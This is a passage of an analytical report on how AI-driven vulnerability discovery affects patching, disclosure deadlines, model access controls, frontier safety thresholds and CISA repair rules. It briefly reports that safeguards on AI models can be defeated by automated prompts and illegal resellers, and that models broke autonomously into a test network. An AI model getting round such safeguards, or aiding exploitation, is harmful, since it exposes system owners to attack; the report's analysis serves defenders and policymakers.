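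But average exposure is a good measure of risk only if attacks are spread over time. An attacker who tries every system on day 1 finds 98% of them unpatched with slow patching and 97% with fast patching. On day 4, when the PaperCut attacker reached their first victim, the figures would be 94% and 88%. Doubling the speed of patching therefore does little against attackers who strike within days. Lohn and Jackson similarly found that installing patches five times faster reduced the peak number of exposed flaws by only about 25%.

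Systems that never get the patch are a bigger problem. If they make up 10% of all systems, patching the others twice as fast leaves average exposure only slightly below its original level, at 63 days instead of 68. If they make up more than about 22%, faster patching no longer compensates for the faster exploit. Average exposure also grows without limit, because these systems stay exposed. In the 10% case, an attacker who returns after a year still finds a tenth of the systems open, however fast the other owners patch.

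The 10% assumption is close to what Qualys measured. Among the KEV flaws it tracked, 9.7% of cases were still unpatched after 280 days. If half of the remaining systems were patched every 43 days, only about 1% would still be unpatched by then.

### How defenders add to the stock of known weaknesses

Defenders also use AI to find new flaws, and each published fix gives attackers another weakness to match to unpatched systems. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw on their own within a year. If a defender finds it first and the software maker publishes a fix, attackers can almost certainly produce an exploit. Owners who install the fix within days face a higher risk until they do, but they remove the 10% risk. Owners who never install it are much worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

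How long this continues depends on whether the supply of flaws runs out. Lohn and Jackson model discovery as a rate that falls over time, with an exponent that sets how fast it falls. The supply is finite if the exponent is above one. For basic automatic tools that feed a program random inputs, they use an exponent of three. If the rate falls daily, such a tool finds in its first ten days over 99% of the flaws it will ever find. For groups of human researchers, they use 0.4. At that exponent, a group has found more than four times as many flaws by day 100 as by day 10, and the total has no limit.

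Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster tools help defenders, who can find and fix all the flaws they can find before release, but that tools as persistent as humans may do more harm than good. So far, AI models look more like the persistent kind. Epoch AI (2026) counted high- and critical-severity CVE entries from 21 major software makers and open-source projects. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. For all organisations that report flaws, Epoch AI's figures are about 5,400 in July, 8,500 in October and 8,000 in November.

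A few months is too short a period to tell whether the supply of flaws is running out, and the levelling off in November could have many causes. Epoch AI also warns that some of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws rather than from better tools. The counts exclude flaws that defenders have found but not yet published.

Urgent patching work doesn't necessarily grow as fast as the number of published flaws. In June 2026, FIRST, the association that publishes EPSS scores, raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000 CVE entries, but Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that the burden of urgent patching had stayed flat. FIRST counted a flaw as urgent if it was in the KEV catalogue or had an EPSS score above 10%. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* puts the urgent share at about 7%. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast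 Update* (jgamblin, 2026) reports that the analysis covered entries published by GitHub and VulnCheck, so it may not hold for other sources.

That finding may also be out of date. Epoch AI's monthly totals add up to more than 109,000 new entries for 2026 by 5 December, far above the forecast. Both of FIRST's criteria also depend on past attacks. If AI makes it worthwhile to exploit flaws that attackers used to ignore, the criteria will miss some of those flaws until attacks begin.

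Attackers keep exploiting old flaws as new ones appear. Halfway through 2026, 46% of the exploited flaws tracked in Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) dated from 2025 or earlier, so system owners have to deal with new flaws in addition to the backlog.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed in Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how much faster flaws can be found than fixed. Since April 2026, Anthropic and its partners have used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software. *Project Glasswing* reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

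| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Some of the reports of flaws may be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an outside check. The figures for the two dates are also not perfectly comparable, because the November update removed many duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

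Anthropic's models had also produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November. The 629 patches are less than 2% of this number, but that percentage makes repair look worse than it is, because a candidate is any crash or suspected flaw, whether or not anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them, but had reported only 1,862 findings to maintainers. The delay therefore begins before maintainers hear of a flaw, partly because checking it and writing a report takes people's time.

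In May, *Project Glasswing* gave three reasons why so few flaws had been patched. Many flaws were still within the usual 90 days before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded, with some asking Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By November, the 90-day period had passed for the flaws reported in May, so it could no longer explain their delay. Finders normally publish a flaw after 90 days even if the maintainer hasn't fixed it, so a long enough backlog could produce publicly known weaknesses with no patch.

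Outside observers have questioned the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" in the lack of patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding details, though it has since published more. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public ledger on behalf of the security company VulnCheck and found 202 fixed flaws, although the dashboard gave 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The backlog is therefore probably less dangerous than Claude's ratings suggest, but neither criticism implies that maintainers are keeping up.

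Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These few cases show that different people sometimes find the same flaws. Defenders' work is clearly worthwhile when attackers would have found the same flaws, but otherwise its value depends more on how quickly owners install the fix.

### Does AI speed up the defenders' other work?

There is some evidence that AI speeds up the checking and repair of flaws, mostly for the people who write software rather than those who run it. If AI only helped defenders find flaws, the backlog of unrepaired ones would keep growing.

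*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could confirm that a reported flaw is real, which would save maintainers much of the checking. It used the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench and gave the agents the application's source code, the suspected type of flaw and its location. The agents confirmed 30% of the flaws within five attempts, compared with 10% for earlier agents that had only the running application. A single agent with the same information confirmed 17.5%, so both the information and dividing the work among several agents helped.

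Defenders normally have this kind of information about their own code, though attackers can read open-source code too. The researchers worked out the locations from the actual fixes and other public sources, so the agents had better location information than many real reports would give them. All 40 flaws were real, so the main test couldn't show how well the agents would handle many reports that are mostly false. When the agents fail to confirm a report, a person still has to check it.

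AI can also write patches. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven automatic systems searched 54 million lines of code. According to Atkinson, they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, along with 18 real ones, and wrote patches for 11 of the real ones. Each completed task cost $152 on average. People still had to test these patches and get them to users.

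Companies seem to repair flaws in their own code much faster than volunteer maintainers repair the flaws reported to them. *Project Glasswing* reports that users of Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 in the tool's first three weeks. Between the project's start and November, volunteer maintainers patched fewer than a third as many of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to fix their own code without going through volunteers and a disclosure process. The comparison is weak evidence about the models, since the two groups had different flaws to fix and some of the companies' flaws may have been trivial.

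The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a pilot in which departments tested AI on their public code. It calls AI promising for setting priorities, reviewing findings and writing patches, but warns that these steps have to fit together without overwhelming the people involved. The pilot's next phase will extend to private code.

Atkinson, the chief information security officer of the non-profit Center for Internet Security, thinks the greatest opportunity for organisations that run other companies' software is to decide quickly whether an advisory applies to them. Staff would check whether they have the affected component, whether anyone can reach the vulnerable part, whether their settings allow the exploit to work, and whether another defence already blocks it. This is matching from the defender's side, and it can show that a patch isn't urgent. A system's owner can answer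 these questions better than an outsider, but an owner who wrongly decides that an advisory doesn't apply will leave the system exposed while believing it is safe.

Atkinson gives no measurements of how much AI would speed this up, and the results above don't measure how quickly owners install patches. AI could help by testing updates and finding forgotten machines, but nothing so far shows that it has shortened the approvals and coordination that cause much of the delay.

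### Which owners gain and which lose

An article in War on the Rocks, a website about defence, advises policymakers to identify especially vulnerable targets instead of trying to decide whether AI favours offence or defence overall. The evidence on patching supports this advice, since the same exploit can be harmless to one system's owner and ruinous to another's.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar forecast in May 2025. Its report *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicts that there will "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that keep pace with attackers who use AI and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. The NCSC attributes this divide to unequal access to AI, and sees only a "remote chance" that everyone will have AI for defence by 2027. It also expects AI to increase attacks on systems that lack security updates.

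Access has been unequal. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it then invited about 150 more. A commentary from the think tank RUSI argues that adequate defence will come to require access to such tools. But access alone won't close the divide, because a school with an excellent model and nobody to install updates still has unpatched servers. The NCSC also thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. That part of the forecast now looks too cautious, given the system Google described in November 2026, although Google's evidence doesn't show how well it works.

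Companies that write and run their own software, such as cloud providers, probably gain the most. They can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix on their own machines, sometimes before anyone outside the company knows about the flaw. People whose phones, browsers and laptops update automatically share much of this benefit. They are mainly at risk in the days or weeks between a fix being published and reaching their devices, and AI makes that gap more dangerous.

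Better matching could leave large organisations with their own security staff either safer or more vulnerable. It can show them which of their thousands of machines need attention, and they can afford the tools. But they tend to have servers and network equipment that take months to patch. Such an organisation's laptops could become much safer while a single piece of network equipment makes it more vulnerable.

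Small companies, schools and public bodies without security staff are more likely to lose, unless a supplier patches their systems for them. A tool that finds weaknesses helps them little if no one can act on the results. Lohn and Jackson also expected automated phishing to reach more of the organisations that attackers used to ignore, and Chauvin makes a similar argument about break-ins.

Owners of equipment that can't be patched lose the most, however good their matching is. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes the NCSC's Chichester telling security staff in June 2026, "We can't patch everything. We all have systems we can't patch." These owners can still use matching to decide which machines to separate from the rest of the network. But a hospital scanner or a factory controller may need its connections to work, and attackers can exploit the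 weakness for as long as they can reach the machine.

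## What would reduce the risk?

Owners who can't patch their systems depend on other people's decisions, such as when software makers release fixes and who gets to use the strongest AI models. The table sorts the main proposals by what they change. Some help only against attacks on known weaknesses, while others also hinder attackers who find new ones.

| Measure | What it changes | Does it also hinder attacks that use newly discovered flaws? |
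|---|---|---|
| More frequent releases, updates without restarts | Time from a fix to a protected machine | Barely |
| Memory-safe languages and hardening | Number of flaws, and how many attackers can use | Yes |
| Patching exposed systems first | Order of repairs | No |
| Temporary shields | Whether attackers can reach or use an open flaw | Only if they cut off access altogether |
| Retiring unsupported systems | Number of systems that never get a fix | Yes, if the replacement is better built |
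| Shorter disclosure deadlines | Time a flaw stays secret and unfixed | Yes, but they can make matching easier |
| Misuse filters, verified access and staged release | Who can use the strongest AI models, and for what | Yes |
| Government repair deadlines | How soon owners install fixes | Barely |

### Faster releases and fewer flaws

Mozilla releases a major version of Firefox every four weeks. Until May 2026, it scheduled one small update in between, and some finished fixes waited weeks for a release. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced that Mozilla would schedule one in each of the three weeks between major versions. Mozilla tests the updates as before and can skip one if there is a reason to.

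The 18 fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied all came out in major versions. A fix finished at a random moment waits an average of 14 days for a four-weekly release, but only three and a half days for a weekly one. The new schedule could save an average of about ten days for each fix shipped in a small update. Mozilla hasn't relaxed its rules on which changes qualify, so some fixes will still wait for the next major version. Even a few days is a long time compared with the hour Mythos Preview needed for its first Firefox exploit. Mozilla could close the gap completely only by keeping the changed code private until release day, which is awkward for a project that develops its software in public.

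*Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, like Mozilla, were fixing near-record numbers of flaws, releasing patches faster, or both. People whose browsers update automatically hardly notice, but an organisation that tests every update first may have twice as many scheduled Firefox releases to test, and updates to other software are growing too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, as saying that large companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

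Updates that need no restart, like Microsoft's hotpatches, remove another part of the delay, the wait for a reboot, but they can't speed up approvals or reach a machine that nobody remembers.

Xiao and colleagues think reducing the number of flaws in software would be a more durable solution than patching them faster. In older languages such as C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers often use such mistakes to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them. Google reported in 2024 that memory flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in five years, while its programmers wrote a growing share of new code in memory-safe languages. But rewriting old code is slow and expensive, and devices already in use keep the code they have. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent logic errors. The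 flaw in cohttp was a logic error, and cohttp is written in OCaml, which is memory-safe.

Hardening leaves a flaw in place but blocks the usual ways of exploiting it. With a hardware shadow stack, for example, the processor keeps a protected copy of the places in the code that a program must return to, and stops the program if an attacker has changed them. Hardening seems to work well, since the standard defences stopped most of the exploits in ExploitGym, although newer models may get past more of them. It works against both published flaws and those that nobody has described.

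### What owners can do

The easiest measure for owners is to change the order in which they patch, for example by ranking flaws on the four criteria in CISA's directive of June 2026, which include exposure to the internet and known use in attacks. CISA analysed one large agency and found that only 1% of its flaws were in the most urgent group and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Owners only have to work out which of their systems are exposed, because CISA publishes its assessment of the other three criteria for every CVE, according to the text of the directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026).

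Patching exposed systems first gives less protection against an attacker who is already inside the network. In the PaperCut campaign, attackers used Windows flaws from 2021 to take over some victims' whole networks, possibly on machines that could not be reached from the internet. An owner who postpones 60% of repairs accepts more of this risk. Dividing the network into separate parts would reduce the risk, because an intruder on the print server could reach fewer of the unpatched machines.

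While they wait for a patch, owners can protect a system temporarily by switching off the affected feature, filtering out requests that look like the exploit, or disconnecting the system from the internet. Measures that block one flaw often do nothing against the next. When a serious Linux flaw called Copy Fail became public in late April 2026, owners could protect their machines by switching off one part of the kernel. About a week later, a researcher disclosed Dirty Frag, which gave attackers the same complete control through other parts of the kernel, so switching off that one part was no longer enough. Disconnecting a system also works against unknown flaws, but many systems are useless without their connection.

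Retiring unsupported systems reduces the risk from machines that faster patching can't reach. In the earlier exposure example, where 10% of systems never get the patch, replacing half of those with systems that do would cut average exposure from 63 days to about 47. Owners often have to buy a new machine to replace one that still works, so many put it off.

Unsafe settings can be fixed without a patch, and attackers are using AI to find more of them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses used were new, and the NCSC believes that standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. But good practice includes prompt patching and a complete inventory, and many organisations have failed for years to achieve these. AI can help with some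 of this work. In July 2026, AISI described how its engineers had used leading models to look for misconfigurations in their own research platform.

### How long should a flaw stay secret?

Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker and allows up to 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularised this norm. The secrecy gives the maker time to fix the flaw, and the deadline puts pressure on makers who would otherwise do nothing. When several suppliers have to fix the same flaw, they may also agree on an embargo, under which none of them publishes anything about it before a set date.

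Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argues that AI has undone the assumptions behind this system. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists four of them:

- The person who found the flaw is probably the only one who knows about it.
- Anyone else who finds it will take time to do so.
- The maker has a comfortable head start on the patch.
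- After the patch comes out, attackers need days or weeks to build an exploit.

Anand's example against the first two is a flaw in an online store that let customers pay nothing. When Anand reported it in April 2026, ten other people had already done so within six weeks. At that rate, about two dozen people would have reported it by day 90, not counting those who found it and kept quiet. Dirty Frag is the example against the third. The researcher who found it had agreed a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions, but others published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distribution had a patch. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. The example against the fourth is an exploit that Anand made in 30 minutes by using a language model to analyze a patch for React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The exploit could only make a server unavailable.

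Anand wants makers to treat every critical flaw as an emergency from the moment someone reports it, and finders to insist on much shorter deadlines. Owners should install patches at once instead of waiting for a monthly maintenance period.

The claim about patches is the best supported, because the experiments by Xiao and colleagues support it too. But it concerns the time after a fix, which a shorter deadline for makers doesn't change. The case for shortening the secret period depends on how often several people find the same flaw, and two examples can't settle that. A flaw that lets people shop for free may be unusually easy to find. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them suggests little overlap between Anthropic's findings and other people's, but it leaves out flaws that others had found and nobody had fixed.

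A shorter deadline also helps only if the maker can meet it. If it can't, the finder publishes a flaw that has no patch, and attackers who would not have found it themselves can start matching it to systems. A large company could probably fix most critical flaws in a week or two, but the volunteers who asked Anthropic to slow down its reports could not. A short deadline for everyone would therefore hurt the users of their software.

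Makers could instead publish less about each flaw. The main objection is that owners need to know which versions have the flaw, whether it affects their settings, and what to switch off until they can patch. CISA's ranking also needs public information about each flaw. Attackers need these details less, because models can often work from the fix alone, and Madhavapeddy thinks a rumour can be enough.

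A compromise is to immediately publish what owners need and hold back anything that mainly helps attackers, such as a working demonstration. Since 2021, Project Zero has normally waited 30 days after a fix before publishing technical details, to give owners time to install it. Holding back details still slows attackers who rely on other people's exploits, but it offers much less protection against someone with a capable model and a copy of the patch.

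### Limiting who can use the models

AI companies try to stop attackers from using their models without shutting out defenders. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models have filters that block some requests as they arrive, such as those for writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, security professionals can keep using the models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI has a separate model for such work. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as a version of Astra built to keep vulnerability research "in scope", which in security testing means within the systems the tester has permission to examine.

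Filters can be very effective against plain requests. GPT-5.5, for example, scored zero on ExploitGym with its normal filters on. But determined attackers may get around them. In February 2026, AISI presented an automated method for producing prompts that defeat the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study also show that many people get some help before the company bans them.

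Requests to match known flaws to unpatched systems are harder to filter than requests to write exploits. An owner and an intruder may both ask which servers on a list run a version with a published flaw, and nothing in the request shows which of them is asking. Strict filters therefore also hinder defenders. Madhavapeddy, for example, had to switch from Claude Fable to a DeepSeek model.

Attackers can do the same, as the PaperCut attacker did. According to Martin, the NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks partly to cheap open models and partly to illegal resellers of access to commercial models. Resellers also undermine verified access, because the person who passes the check may not be the one who uses the model. Developers can't withdraw access to open-weight models once people have copies.

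Staged release gives defenders a strong model before others get it. Its value depends on how long models without access limits take to catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder.

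If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, open models would have caught up with it between August and November. AISI warns that it can't predict from this estimate whether open models will repeat the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even seven months would have been too short for many maintainers, given how few of the flaws reported by Anthropic they had patched by early November. Staged release helps most where a company can find and fix flaws in its own software and update it within that time.

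### What the cyber thresholds count

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which model abilities would lead them to add stronger protections. They occasionally revise these frameworks, and this report describes the wording from 2025.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels for cyber abilities. A model reached "High" if it removed obstacles to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reached "Critical" if it could build zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Exploiting known weaknesses could therefore count towards High, but Critical mainly covered new flaws and new methods.

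Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no cyber level that automatically triggered stronger protections. It listed cyber operations as an ability to watch, with examples such as new zero-day exploits, complex malware, and large intrusions that are hard to detect. The criterion in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was whether a model gave enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale. That wording comes closest to covering the mass use of known weaknesses, because it depends on the harm, not on how new the method is.

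A recent test by AISI gives an idea of what the Critical level covers. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the standard recommendations for defence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the detailed results.

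| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the Critical level. That seems fair under the part of the definition about well-defended targets, but the conditions were easier than in a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of a security team matters a good deal because the NCSC finds that the AI tools attackers now use are easy to detect.

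Zero Energy shows that a strong model can get into a network whose owner has done most things right. Patching faster would do little for such an owner, who needs measures such as hardening and better detection that also work against new flaws.

A test like this can't show how many badly defended organisations a weaker model could break into. A model that fails against every well-defended network but gets into 4% of ordinary ones could still break into 400 organisations out of 10,000. The PaperCut attacker did damage on about that scale with a DeepSeek model. A threshold for matching would have to be based on how many typical networks one person could break into with a given model and budget. The small, weakly defended network in AISI's earlier tests is closer to this than Zero Energy is, but one network can't represent thousands of different ones.

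### Repair deadlines for government agencies

CISA's directive of June 2026 also requires US federal agencies to fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four criteria for urgency. Inside Privacy reports that the other deadlines range up to 60 days, and that the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade or rebuild. If an agency can't install a patch in time, it can change its deadline by taking the system off the internet.

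For the most urgent flaws, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. CISA recommends that staff identify affected systems within two hours of the flaw being added to the KEV catalogue, save evidence before they patch, and finish a report within 72 hours. These checks take skilled people away from other repairs, but they can reveal attacks from before the patch existed, which makes them the only part of the directive that helps much against zero-days.

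Agencies have to meet the directive's deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued it, so there are no results yet. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for the US government, has given cloud providers until the same date to adopt equivalent rules.

Chris Butera of CISA told reporters that CISA had discussed the new deadlines with several agencies in advance. He expects agencies to have time for urgent patches because they can postpone so many others. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can patch in three days and expects such deadlines to be frequent, CyberScoop reports. Both could be right about the workload, since an agency with 100,000 open cases would still have 1,000 urgent repairs if only 1% were urgent.

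The three-day limit also starts too late for the first victims. A flaw can meet all four criteria only after CISA adds it to the KEV catalogue, which requires evidence of an attack. CISA listed the PaperCut flaw of 2023 about a week after attacks began, so even under the new rules, an agency could have met its deadline after an intruder had already been in its systems for a week.

CISA's 2021 directive also set deadlines for fixing KEV flaws. It required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that were late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA officials justify the new approach partly with Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of KEV flaws in 2025 than the year before. But Verizon's figures cover organisations in general, and the directive didn't apply to most of them,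 so the figures don't show whether deadlines work. A better test would compare how quickly federal agencies and similar organisations without deadlines fixed the same flaws.

CISA encourages everyone else to follow the directive, and Garrity told CyberScoop that India and the United Kingdom have issued similar guidance. But a recommended deadline doesn't give a school or small company the staff or money to meet it.
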